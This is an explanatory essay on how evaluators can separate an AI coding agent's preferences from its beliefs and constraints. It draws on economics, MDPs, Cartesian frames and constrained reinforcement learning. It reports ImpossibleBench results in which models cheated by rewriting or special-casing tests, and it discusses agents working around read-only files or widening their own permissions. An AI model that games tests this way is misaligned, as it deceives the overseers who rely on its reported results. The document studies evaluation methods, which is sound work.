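# Separating an AI agent's preferences from its options and constraints

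## Preferences, beliefs and constraints as three causes of a choice

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that takes actions in an environment to carry out a task. Its choice of action depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes (its preferences), what it takes to be true (its beliefs) and what it can or may do (its constraints). Developers care most about the preferences, because an agent carries them into untested situations. But developers observe behaviour, which all three causes shape at once. Economists have tried to infer preferences from choices since the 1930s, and machine-learning researchers have tried since about 2000. People who evaluate language models now face the same problem.

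Suppose a coding agent's program fails a test, a short piece of code that checks whether the program gives the right output. The agent can repair the program, edit the test until it passes, or ask a person. In 200 runs it never edits the test. It may prefer an honest failure to a faked pass. But the test file may be read-only, so that the agent could not edit it whatever it preferred. The agent may also not know that the file exists. Or it may know about the file, be able to edit it, and rank a faked pass quite high, but expect someone to check and penalise it.

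The 200 runs fit all four explanations equally well, but the explanations predict different behavior when the evaluator changes the agent's situation. If the file permission was the cause, the agent should start editing once the evaluator makes the file writable and tells it so. If the agent didn't know about the file, it should start editing once the task description names the file. If it expected a penalty, it should start editing once it receives a believable assurance that nobody checks. Only an agent that ranks editing low keeps repairing or asking through all of these changes.

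These causes can overlap. If a file is read-only and the agent also doesn't know about it, fixing only one of these problems won't change the agent's behavior, so an evaluator who tries the changes one at a time may wrongly conclude that the agent prefers not to edit the file. It is safer to test all eight combinations of the three changes. Even then, "it does not want to" is partly a residual category, because it includes any cause the evaluator forgot to test, such as the agent not having worked out how to write to the file. The evaluator can also look for positive evidence of a preference by making honest repair harder. An agent that ranks editing low should then try asking a person before it resorts to editing the test.

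Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, ran something close to this experiment on that year's models. They altered the tests for tasks from two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, to contradict the written specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. On the SWE-bench tasks with self-contradictory tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, although the instructions forbade it to modify tests and told it to stop and point out flawed ones.

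The researchers then changed the agents' environment. Making the tests read-only worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by rewriting them, but left other methods open, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero. When the researchers gave agents a phrase they could submit to flag the task for a human and end the run, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

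GPT-5's cheating rates of 54% and 9% count passes, so they should not be read as measures of how much it wants to cheat. If a read-only file blocks an attempt to cheat, the attempt counts as honesty, and the rate falls whether or not the model's preferences have changed. Without the flag, an agent that had found the contradiction still had to continue for a fixed number of turns while receiving messages about failed submissions. The flag gave it a way to stop. This enlarged its option set (everything it could do at the moment of choice), which plausibly explains most of the drop. But a dedicated flag is also evidence that whoever wrote the instructions expects some tasks to be broken, so it changes the agent's beliefs too. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of the added option.

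### The beliefs, preferences and constraints model

Economics has a standard version of this three-way division. *Towards a Unified Behavioral Science* (Gintis, 2006) describes decision making as "optimizing a preference function subject to informational and material constraints". Economists usually call this the rational actor model, but Gintis renamed it the beliefs, preferences and constraints model because he found that the word "rational" misled people.

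*Behavioral Game Theory and Contemporary Economic Theory* (Gintis, 2005) sets out the model's two requirements. The agent must be able to compare any two options, and its ranking must be transitive: if it ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then it ranks x at least as high as z. If the set of options is finite and the agent always takes one of its top-ranked options, a utility function can assign each option a number so that the agent behaves as if it were maximising that number. The agent doesn't have to be selfish. It doesn't have to think either, and biologists use the model for fruit flies and spiders. We can therefore speak of a coding agent's preferences without claiming that it has feelings about tests.

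The model must treat beliefs separately because an agent chooses from the options it thinks it has. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, illustrates this with Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison, although he could in fact have eloped with her. Anyone who inferred his preferences from his choice alone would conclude that he preferred death to eloping with Juliet. The coding agent that does not know about the test file also has a false belief about which options are available. The agent that expects a penalty instead has a belief about the consequences of an option it knows it has.

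*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) adds a component that economists tend to leave implicit, a decision mechanism that turns beliefs and preferences into an action. An agent may act badly because it misunderstands the situation, because it prefers a bad outcome, or because its action doesn't follow from its beliefs and preferences. The paper studies a language-model agent in a text-based grid world, where the researchers know every state and the best action in each, and reports evidence of a gap between belief and action. A coding agent could similarly know about the file, prefer asking to editing, and edit anyway.

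Geoffrey Hodgson, also an economist, has objected to Gintis's model since 2007. In *Rationality versus program-based behavior* (2007), he argues that the model "relies ubiquitously on auxiliary assumptions" and loses much of its meaning when people apply it to humans and other organisms alike, though he does not claim that evidence refutes it. He prefers to speak of "program-based behavior". In *Altruism and morality* (2025), he argues that no behaviour can count against the theory, because nobody observes utility and a defender can always add a taste or a belief that makes a choice maximising. Somebody who takes an option worth $4 over one worth $5 may enjoy losing. A diner who orders steak one day and fish the next may be inconsistent, or may have seen a television report about mad cow disease in between. Hodgson also criticises the theory for being so general that it would fit even robots.

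Gintis concedes a good deal of this. He writes that the model, like differential equations, is too general to explain much without auxiliary assumptions. But he replies that anyone who explains behavior by an unusual preference must verify by experiment that the preference exists, and that the same applies to an added belief or constraint.

That reply seems stronger for software than for people. An evaluator can check the permission on the test file, search the log for when the agent listed the directory, and restart the agent from the same point with one line of the prompt changed. The evaluator can even test Hodgson's alternative. Suppose training has left the agent with a reflex never to write to a file with "test" in its name. The evaluator can rename the file or move the expected values into a settings file. An agent with only the reflex should then edit the file, while an agent that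 ranks faked passes low should still leave it alone.

Part of the objection still holds. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that many similar attributions of belief can give the same predictions in every situation that matters, in which case there may be no fact about which one the system has. "It dislikes editing tests" and "it believes that users never want their tests edited, and it wants what users want" might be such a pair, unless someone can observe the agent with a user who clearly wants the test edited.

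### The three causes in a Markov decision process

A coding agent takes a sequence of actions, and each one changes what it can do next. The usual mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it as a shared framework for economists and machine-learning researchers who infer preferences from behaviour. The parts of a Markov decision process correspond to preferences, beliefs and constraints, though not one to one.

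| Part | In the coding example | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| State s | program broken, test failing, file writable or not | the agent's picture of the state is a belief |
| Available actions A(s) | repair, edit, ask | constraint |
| Transition law p(s′\|s, a) | chance that a repair works, or that somebody notices an edit | constraint as a fact; belief as the agent's estimate |
| Reward function r(s, a) | worth of a pass, cost of a penalty | preference |
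| Discount factor β, between 0 and 1 | how much a later penalty counts now | preference |
| Policy π | how often the agent repairs, edits or asks in each state | result of all the others |

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, in which a reward t steps ahead counts for only β to the power t of its size. The value of taking action a in state s is therefore

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),$$

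where V(s′) is the value of carrying on as well as possible from the next state. An agent without noise takes the available action with the highest Q.

The transition law appears under both constraints and beliefs because the actual law constrains the agent, while the agent acts on its own estimate of that law. Economists often assume that the two match. They call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as strong. It can easily be false for the coding agent, which may expect a check that nobody carries out. A read-only file can also be modelled in two ways. The modeller can remove "edit" from A(s), or keep it and have the transition law return an error message and an unchanged file. The choice depends on where the modeller draws the boundary between agent and environment.

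A made-up example shows how a belief can be mistaken for a preference. Ignoring the option of asking, suppose an honest repair is worth 1 and editing the test gives an immediate reward of 3. With probability q, someone notices the edit and a penalty of 10 follows one step later. A discount factor of 0.8 reduces that penalty to 8, so editing is worth 3 − 8q. An agent that believes q is 0.5 values editing at −1, two less than repair. An agent with the same rewards that believes q is 0 values editing at 3, two more than repair.

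Real agents do not take the best action every time, so the model needs a rule for noisy choice. The common one is the softmax choice rule:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/\sigma}}.$$

Here b runs over all the actions available in state s, and σ is the temperature. As σ approaches zero, the agent almost always takes the best option, and as σ grows, its choice approaches uniformly random. With two options, a utility gap of 2 and a temperature of 1, the agent takes the better option about 88% of the time. The agent that fears detection therefore edits in about 12% of runs, but in about 88% once it is convinced that nobody checks. A second agent expects no penalty but assigns editing a value of −1. It also edits in about 12% of runs, and assuring it that nobody checks doesn't change that rate.

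Only the ratio of gap to temperature matters, so a gap of 4 at temperature 2 gives 88% as well. Rawat and Rust show that the rule has two quite different origins. In the economists' version the agent always picks its best option, but part of what it cares about is invisible to the observer, to whom the choice looks random. In the machine-learning version the agent gets a bonus for randomising. The formula is the same, and behaviour alone does not tell an observer which story is true. (This temperature is also not the sampling temperature that developers set when a language model generates text.)

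The rule gives every available action a probability above zero. An agent with a gap of 2 at temperature 1 would have edited the test in about 24 of the 200 runs, but the agent never did. At 95% confidence, this indicates either that the gap was at least 4.2 times the temperature or that the agent could not edit the test. More runs without an edit could never prove that editing was impossible, although a single edit would have proved that it was possible.

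### What "fixed constraints" means

An agent may behave the same way because it has a strong preference or because another option is unavailable, so an evaluator needs to know the constraints independently of the behavior. In work on preferences, "fixed constraints" are ones that the evaluator sets and knows, and that the agent cannot change during a trial. They can vary between trials, and usually should. If a file is read-only in every run, the evaluator learns nothing about whether the agent would edit it if it could.

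Gintis describes an experiment by Andreoni and Miller (2002) in which each subject received a sum of money and decided how much to pass to a stranger. The experimenters varied the sum and how much a subject had to give up for the stranger to gain one unit. The budget was fixed and known for each choice, but it changed between choices, so the experimenters could infer each subject's preferences from how they responded. Three quarters of the subjects gave something away, and 98% made choices compatible with one consistent ranking. Zhong and colleagues similarly varied the constraints on AI agents by running the same tasks with tests that the agents could write to, could only read, or could not see.

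Changing a constraint helps reveal an agent's preferences only if the agent notices the change. Gintis allows preferences to be inferred from choices under varying constraints only where agents "can intelligently vary their behavior in response to novel conditions". A coding agent that met a permission error early in a run may not try the file again after the evaluator unlocks it, because it still believes the file is locked. The evaluator therefore has to announce the change or check the log for signs that the agent noticed it. An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and treat a test file as read-only when the agent has the rights to change the permission itself. Editing the file then takes two commands instead of one, but an agent that leaves it alone is still turning down an available option.

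## Deciding what counts as the agent's action

Defining an agent's option set requires deciding where the agent ends and its environment begins. When a coding agent can remove a test file's write protection itself, an evaluator has to decide whether that protection is part of the environment or something the agent chooses. If it counts as the agent's choice, 200 runs without an edit are evidence of restraint, but otherwise they are evidence only that the file was locked.

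The line is hard to place for language-model agents because the model only produces text and reaches the file through a second program, the runtime. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes how the runtime puts the run's history and the list of tools into the model's input, then interprets the model's output as a tool call or a final answer. The model and the runtime therefore produce the policy together, and the same model may have a different option set in another runtime. If the runtime offers no tool for writing files, the model can compose a good edit, but the test will not change. An evaluator who counts the runtime as part of the agent will say that the agent could not edit the test, while one who counts only the model will say that it tried and the environment did not respond.

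### Tokens, tool calls and plans

A designer also has to decide how large a single action is. The smallest candidate is the token, the word or word fragment that a language model generates at each step. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (2026) counts every generated token that affects later computation as an action decision, because it aims to make agents run more efficiently, which depends on the number of tokens. At this level, the agent's options are the tokens in its vocabulary. It can always start typing the command that edits the test, so write-protecting the test changes only what the command does.

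Other researchers treat a complete tool call or response as one action. In *CAPO* (2026), a method for training agents, the environment advances once per complete action, and the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(a|s) = \prod_{i} \pi(a_i \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

If a model picks each of a command's four tokens with probability 0.9, the whole command has a probability of about 0.66. *Let It Flow* (2025) treats each chunk of tokens between one interaction with the environment and the next as an action, on the grounds that most tokens have no effect outside the model. *Stratagem* (2026), which trains models through self-play, treats each full response as an action, including the reasoning before the move. Its reasons are practical. A reward that arrives only at the end is hard to apportion among thousands of tokens, and a single token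 is rarely a meaningful unit of reasoning. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run both as turns and as the tokens within them, with one reward on the last token of the run.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, allows an action to be a sequence of simpler ones, so "try to repair the program twice, then edit the test" can count as a single choice. An evaluator who works with individual tool calls would see two choices to repair the program followed by one to edit the test, and might conclude that the agent's preference had changed.

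Researchers mostly pick one of these levels to make training work or to save computation, but the choice can change which option an agent appears to prefer, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose an agent repairs the program in 40% of runs and edits the test in 60%, and it has three editing commands that it uses equally often. If an evaluator treats "edit" as a single option, the softmax choice rule implies that the agent values editing above repair by ln 1.5, or about 0.4, times the temperature. If another evaluator treats each command as a separate option, repair has 40% and each editing command has 20%. The same rule then implies that the agent values repair above each editing command by ln 2, or about 0.7, times the temperature.

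### Cartesian frames

In 2020 Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a theory that makes the line between agent and environment explicit and lets people move it. He set it out in a series of posts beginning with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) presented part of the theory to philosophers.

A Cartesian frame has three parts: a set A of acts open to the agent, a set E of states the environment may be in, and a function that maps each act a and state e to the resulting world, written a · e. One can draw it as a table with acts as rows, environment states as columns and worlds in the cells. The frame describes what an agent could do, without utilities or probabilities, so an evaluator can settle the option set before asking what the agent wants.

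Let S be a set of worlds, such as all the worlds in which the test has changed. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, the slides of a talk, defines what the agent can do about S as follows:

- S is ensurable if some act leads to a world in S whatever state the environment is in: there is an a such that, for every e, a · e is in S.
- S is preventable if some act leads to a world outside S whatever state the environment is in: there is an a such that, for every e, a · e is not in S.
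- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

In table form, an outcome is ensurable if at least one row lies entirely inside it, and preventable if at least one row lies entirely outside it. Here is the coding agent with two acts and two environment states, on the assumption that repairs always work:

| | File writable | File read-only |
|---|---|---|
| **Repair** | program repaired, test intact | program repaired, test intact |
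| **Edit the test** | test changed | error message, test intact |

The agent can prevent "test changed" by repairing the program, but cannot ensure it, because the edit row includes a cell in which the test is intact. So the agent does not control whether the test changes. It does control whether the program is repaired, because it can ensure this by repairing and prevent it by trying to edit.

Now suppose the agent can set the file's permission itself. Garrabrant and his co-authors call the corresponding operation internalizing. It sorts the environment's states into groups and gives the agent the choice of group. With one group for "writable" and one for "read-only", nothing remains for the environment to decide, and the table has a single column:

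| Act | Result |
|---|---|
| Make writable, repair | program repaired, test intact |
| Make writable, edit | test changed |
| Make read-only, repair | program repaired, test intact |
| Make read-only, edit | error message, test intact |

The agent can now ensure "test changed" by performing the second act. The files, the commands and the log of the 200 runs are the same as before. But someone who uses the first table and finds that the file was read-only throughout will say that the agent could not change the test, while someone who uses the second will say that it could have but did not.

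An evaluator can also make "test changed" ensurable without giving the agent power over the permission. Garrabrant and colleagues define an operation called assuming, which deletes columns. If the evaluator makes the file writable and knows that it stays writable, this operation deletes the read-only column and leaves only "test changed" in the edit row. The permission is still a constraint set by the evaluator, and an agent that repairs has chosen not to make an edit that would have worked.

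Deleting rows has the opposite effect. The theory's term for this is committing, because an agent that commits itself to some of its acts gives up the rest. If an agent never edits tests because its training has made it very averse to doing so, a modeller could describe it with a table that has no edit row. "Test changed" would then again be something the agent could not bring about. That seems a mistake if the aim is to learn about preferences, because a modeller who did this for every strong disposition would have nothing left to explain by preferences.

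Internalizing can also go too far. Once the environment has only one state left, the agent can ensure any outcome in the table, so everything that fails to happen counts as something the agent "did not do". If a system administrator sets the permission, the second table describes the coding agent and the administrator as a team. The team could have changed the test and did not, but the coding agent alone still could not have changed it. Garrabrant and colleagues intend the theory partly for such cases, in which a company, a department and an employee are all agents with different acts.

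A row of a frame can be a whole plan, not just a single command. An agent that checks the file's permission before it acts has two further options, "edit only if the file is writable" and "edit only if it is read-only". It still can't ensure "test changed", because no option changes a read-only file, but it can now ensure that it attempts an edit exactly when the edit would work. These conditional options can be built from "repair" and "edit", but that doesn't make "repair" and "edit" more basic. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* makes this point with a parallel example about carrying an umbrella in the rain, where one could equally start from "match the weather" and "go against it" and build the unconditional options from those.

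The same post proves that an agent cannot both observe and control the same fact within one frame, provided the environment has at least one state. In this theory, an agent observes a fact if it can make its action depend on that fact. An agent that looks up the permission can act on the answer and can also hold a false belief about the permission, while an agent that sets the permission is choosing it. Moving the line therefore changes the permission from a constraint the agent has beliefs about into a matter of its preferences.

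The definitions are very strict for practical use. Garrabrant adds to his umbrella example a state in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent then controls nothing, because the column for that state contains the same world in every row. A column for "the server crashes before the run starts" would likewise leave the coding agent with no control. An evaluator who wants to use the theory has to assume such states never occur or assign probabilities to the columns, a step the 2021 paper leaves for later work.

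### Agency relative to a reference frame

The boundary is only one of several choices an observer makes in calling something an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system has agency depends on a reference frame, which is a set of commitments the observer brings. They take four properties from an existing definition of agency and argue that each depends on such a commitment.

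Treating a system as an individual requires drawing a boundary around it. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on the activity. A coding agent's runtime may likewise count as part of the agent or of its surroundings.

The system must also be the source of its own action. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. To tell such cases apart in general, an observer needs a causal model, and the answer can depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose a coding agent leaves tests alone because its prompt forbids edits. If the causal model includes a variable for the prompt's author, the observer may attribute the restraint to the author. The observer can't do this with a model that starts at the agent's output.

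Normativity means that the system pursues a goal. But one can describe any system as pursuing some goal. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Ruling out such descriptions requires a further principle, such as preferring explanations that are simple or that predict well.

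A system is adaptive if it changes its outputs in response to its inputs. A fixed policy does this in one sense, because it picks different actions in different states. But it always picks the same action in the same state, so an observer may decide that it isn't adaptive.

Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical and that a formal proof has yet to come. Their conclusion covers any measurement of agency, but some of their premises claim less. For instance, they claim only that two plausible choices of causal variables lead to different verdicts in some cases. That doesn't make the choice arbitrary in every case, and an engineer who can delete a line from the prompt and rerun the agent has a good way to find out which variables matter. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention one candidate rule, drawn from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, of choosing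 the frame that best explains and predicts the system.

### The boundary and the optimal policy

Abel and colleagues' treatment of individuality relies partly on an earlier mathematical paper, Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019). The paper considers a program that learns to play a video game from images of the screen, which it first reduces to a lower resolution. One can count that step as part of the environment or as part of the agent. The program behaves the same under either description, but the value of the best action, Q, will generally differ, because two situations that look different on the full screen may look the same on the reduced one.

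The optimal policy can differ too, even when the reward function is the same. In a case that Jiang constructs, the agent's early choices determine a number p between 0.5 and 1. The agent then lands in state A with probability p and in state B otherwise, and it earns 1 if it picks the action that matches the state and 0 if it doesn't. If the boundary lets the agent see which state it is in, it always earns 1, so it has no reason to care about p. If some processing step hides the state, the agent does best to pick the action that matches A every time. It then earns p on average, so the optimal policy makes p as large as possible.

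An evaluator who watches an agent neglect p therefore can't infer its preferences without knowing what it observes. If the agent prefers to get the reward, neglecting p is a poor strategy when it can't observe the state but a good one when it can. The same problem arises when a coding agent's runtime shortens long messages and cuts off the line reporting that the test file is writable. If the runtime counts as part of the environment, the agent chose sensibly given what it observed. If the runtime counts as part of the agent, the agent received the information and didn't use it.

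Jiang also lists what stays the same. The average reward that a given policy earns from the usual starting states does not depend on the boundary, since one can estimate it simply by running the policy. Many learning algorithms also behave identically wherever the analyst draws the line. The boundary affects the standard of optimal behaviour, and anyone who infers a reward function on the assumption that the agent behaves optimally is relying on that standard. (Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's Proposition 10 here, but that proposition is about whether data can verify a certain assumption in learning theory. The changing optimal policy comes from a separate example.)

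### Whether preferences are an artefact of the frame

Given these results, one could object that inferred preferences depend on the evaluator's choice of frame. An evaluator infers preferences from an agent's choices among a set of options, and both the option set and the optimal policy depend on the frame. If the evaluator is free to choose the frame, a statement such as "this agent prefers not to edit tests" seems to reflect that choice as much as any fact about the agent.

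Part of the answer is that evaluators have less freedom than this suggests. Whether the coding agent can lift the write protection is a factual question, which the evaluator can answer by running the command from the agent's account. If the command works, the first table above is wrong about that agent. In other cases, people who use different frames are talking about different systems. A model may be willing to edit tests while the product built around it, which includes a command filter, never does. Both can be true, just as a company may have a policy that one of its employees dislikes. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply about boundaries and answer that their argument also rests on the other three properties.

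An experiment can sometimes settle how much to count as one action, even though this looks more like a free choice. The agent in the earlier example repairs in 40% of runs and uses each of three editing commands in 20%. Suppose the evaluator removes two of the editing commands. If the agent was choosing among four separate commands by the softmax rule, repair and the remaining edit keep their odds of 40 to 20, so repairs should rise to 67% of runs. If it first decides whether to edit and only then how, repairs should stay at 40%. The evaluator has to make sure that the agent doesn't take the missing commands as a hint that it shouldn't edit. Garrabrant and colleagues treat two acts as one if they lead to the same world in every environment state, which is a formal counterpart of the second view. Whether the three editing commands lead to the same world depends on how much detail the description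 of a world includes, since each command leaves a different line in the log.

Some conclusions still hold when the frame changes. For an agent that leaves a writable test alone in 200 runs, the bound of 4.2 temperatures applies when "edit" counts as a single option. If there are instead three equally attractive editing commands, each must lie at least 5.3 temperatures below repair. The size of the gap depends on the frame, but repair ranks above editing in both cases. For the agent with the 40% repair rate, the ranking itself depended on the frame, so an evaluator should not report a preference until the experiment with the missing commands is done.

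Where no experiment decides what counts as the agent's action, the evaluator can still choose a boundary between agent and environment and report it. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent relative to an interface, which is a stated set of actions and a stated set of observations. The agent is a function from the history so far to probabilities over those actions. The definition is symmetric, so swapping the two sets turns the agent into an environment and the environment into an agent. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which studies how agents make consumer choices on web pages, gives an experimental example. It specifies the states, actions and observations, and the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. Each run ends when the agent completes the task or reaches a maximum number of actions. The paper also specifies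 the interventions, which alter an observation before the agent receives it. A reader can therefore tell which changes the experimenters made and on which side of the boundary they made them.

In such a report on the coding agent, an evaluator would name the model and the runtime, specify whether an action is a token, a command or a plan, and list the available commands. The evaluator would also describe what the agent sees and identify who can change the file's permission. Two evaluators who use the same description can then check each other's results, and any remaining disagreement is about the agent.

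A published frame can still be wrong if the agent finds a way around a limit that the evaluator assumed was fixed. A result in one frame also may not hold in another, and new situations tend to bring new tools and a new runtime. The best available check is to repeat the measurement in several frames similar to the ones the agent will meet.

A frame is also hard to define in advance when the agent can add to its own options. A coding agent with access to a command line can write itself a new tool halfway through a run, or start a second agent with different permissions. A list of single commands drawn up at the start will leave out what the new tool or second agent makes possible. A list of whole plans would include it, since the agent could choose "write a tool that changes permissions, then edit the test" from the beginning, but nobody can list all the plans that a command line allows.

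## Building constraints into an agent

Suppose a designer has decided what counts as the coding agent's action and now wants it to stop editing tests. The designer can remove test editing from the agent's options, cap how often the agent does it on average, subtract a penalty from the reward when it does, or let the agent choose and then override the choice. The agent optimises something different under each method, so its behaviour may also differ when the situation changes.

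Suppose an agent can edit the test, which earns a training reward of 10, or repair the program, which earns 6. With no limit in place, the agent edits the test. If the designer removes that option, the agent repairs the program, and it would do so even if the reward for editing were a million. If the designer instead sets a penalty of 3 for editing, the net reward for editing is 7, which is still more than 6, so the agent goes on editing. A penalty of 5 lowers the net reward to 5, and the agent switches to repairing the program. But if the reward for editing then rises to 12, the net reward is 7 and the agent returns to editing. The penalty, unlike removing the option, works only while it is larger than the difference between the two rewards.

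If A is capped at 20% of runs, the agent edits in 20% of runs and takes the other option in the rest, earning 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 on average. If the value of A rises to 12, the average rises to 7.2, but the agent still edits in only 20% of runs.

| Method | What the agent maximises | Has the reward function changed? | A pays 10 | A pays 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A | original reward, over the remaining actions | no | B | B |
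| Cap A at 20% | original reward, over policies within the cap | no, but the problem gains a cost and a threshold | A in 20% of runs | A in 20% of runs |
| Penalty of 5 | reward minus penalty | yes | B | A |
| Override A | depends on the learning algorithm | no | depends | depends |

### Removing an action and pricing it

Engineers use the term "action masking" for removing actions from an agent's options. Under the softmax choice rule, the remaining actions keep the same odds relative to one another, as in the earlier example of the removed editing commands.

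A designer can apply a mask during training or afterwards. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) reports that masks helped most early in training, when an agent would otherwise have to discover the basic rules by trial and error. However, masks that enforced overly strict rules of thumb kept the agent from learning the best policy. The timing also affects how an evaluator should interpret the agent's behavior after lifting the mask. An agent that trained without the mask has learned how much reward it gets for editing a test and can act on that. An agent that trained with the mask from the start has never edited a test, so its first choices without the mask may reflect little more than the arbitrary values of its untrained estimates.

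Removing an action is harder with a language model, because it can write any text. *VAM* (2026), a method for training language models that uses chess as its test case, adds a list of permitted actions to the state. If the model picks an action outside the list, it receives a fixed penalty and the run ends. *VAM* calls this a mask, but the model can still take a forbidden action and receive the penalty. The optimal policy is guaranteed to give forbidden actions zero probability only in the limit as the penalty goes to infinity.

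A finite penalty can be enough for an agent that always takes its best option. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) shows that a fixed penalty can be made large enough if there are bounds on how much the agent can value its options, but not otherwise. If A is never worth more than 12 to the agent and B is never worth less than 6, any penalty above 6 on A keeps the agent from choosing it. The designer has to know those bounds in advance, and they may not hold for tasks nobody has thought of yet.

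A noisy agent needs a larger penalty. With A at 10, a penalty of 5 and a softmax temperature of 1, the agent still edits in about 27% of runs. The penalty must be about 11 to bring that below one run in a thousand, and no finite penalty brings it to zero.

The size of a penalty is also weak evidence of how much the designer minds an edit. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish the task a designer has in mind from the reward function that conveys it to the agent. A designer who subtracts 5 for editing a test may think edits are never acceptable and have picked 5 because that value worked.

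### The constrained Markov decision process

The cap in the example is a small case of a constrained Markov decision process. This has the states, actions, transition law, reward function r and discount factor β of an ordinary Markov decision process. It adds one or more cost functions c₁, …, cₙ and a threshold dᵢ for each. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i \quad \text{for } i=1,\dots,n.$$

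The expectations also average over a run's possible starting states. The example has one decision, one cost (1 for an edit and 0 for a repair) and a threshold of 0.2.

The thresholds limit averages, so no single run can break a 20% cap on test edits. An agent that has just edited a test may still be within the cap. To rule out edits altogether, the designer has to set the threshold to zero.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) describes how constrained problems differ from ordinary ones. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, but a constrained one may not. If the coding agent had to do the same thing in every run, the best it could do within the cap would be to repair every time and earn 6 instead of 6.8. Designers may still want a predictable agent, but finding out whether any policy without randomness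 meets the thresholds is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly for every large problem.

The best behaviour in one state can also depend on how often the agent starts in others. Suppose that a cap lets an agent edit in an average of 20% of its training tasks, and that editing yields more reward than repair in only half of them. The agent has no reason to edit in the other half, so it can use its whole allowance on the tempting tasks and edit in 40% of them. An agent trained only on tempting tasks would edit in 20%. An evaluator who tested both agents on the same tempting task would find the first editing twice as often as the second, although they have the same reward function and cap. To interpret the rates, the evaluator would need to know the mix of tasks that the cap was averaged over.

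The usual way to train for a constrained problem is the Lagrangian method. Write J_r(π) for the expected sum of rewards and J_c(π) for the expected sum of costs. With a single cost, the method looks for a solution to

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_\pi \; \big[\, J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\,\big].$$

The number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, is a price per unit of cost. While it stays fixed, the agent faces an ordinary problem with the reward r − λc. Training improves the policy at the current price and adjusts the price as well, raising it when the average cost is above the threshold and lowering it when the cost is below:

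$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where η is a small step size.

For an agent that edits in a share p of runs, the quantity in the square brackets is 6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.2). The agent does best to edit every time if λ is below 4, and never to edit if λ is above 4. At exactly 4, the expression equals 6.8 whatever p is. If A's reward rises to 12, this balancing value of λ rises to 6. The cap can therefore still hold after a change in A's reward that makes a fixed penalty of 5 too small, provided that the agent is still training and λ can adjust.

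Szepesvári explains why it doesn't work to find the right penalty weight once, fix it and train an ordinary agent on r − 4c. At a weight of 4, the agent is indifferent between all editing rates, so nothing makes it choose 20%. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time no matter what, every strategy does equally well, but only playing each move a third of the time leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. The constrained agent likewise needs the one editing rate at which the weight would stay at 4 if it were free to adjust.

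Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, compared fixed penalties with one that adjusts during training. They trained six simulated robots to move while keeping the average torque in their motors below 25%. A fixed penalty of 0.1 was too low for the swimming robot, which used 32.8%. The same penalty was so high for the HalfCheetah robot that its torque fell to about 14% and its reward to roughly zero, compared with 2,990 without a penalty. With the adjustable penalty, HalfCheetah's reward was 1,547 at a torque of 26.7%, slightly over the limit, and the swimmer's was 72.7 at 24%. The method did badly on a walking robot, which already met the limit without a penalty and had a reward of 3,364. With the adjustable penalty, its reward was 592 and its torque ended just above the limit. Still, the results support the view that a penalty that works well for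 one task may be ineffective or very harmful in another.

Tessler and colleagues update the policy quickly and the weight on the penalty for violating the constraint slowly, as is usual in this literature. They prove that, under certain assumptions, training settles on a policy that meets the constraint. Szepesvári argues that the penalty weight should be updated faster than the policy, and shows a simulation with one state and two actions in which updating the policy faster makes it swing between its extremes forever.

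The coding example behaves like his simulation. While the price is below 4, the agent always edits, and each edit raises the price by 0.8 of a step. When the price is above 4, the agent never edits, and the price falls by 0.2 of a step each time. The agent therefore edits about 20% of the time over the course of training, but whenever training stops, the resulting model either always edits or never does. A noisy agent should swing less, because its editing rate changes gradually with the price. An evaluator should still measure the finished model's editing rate rather than assume it equals the cap.

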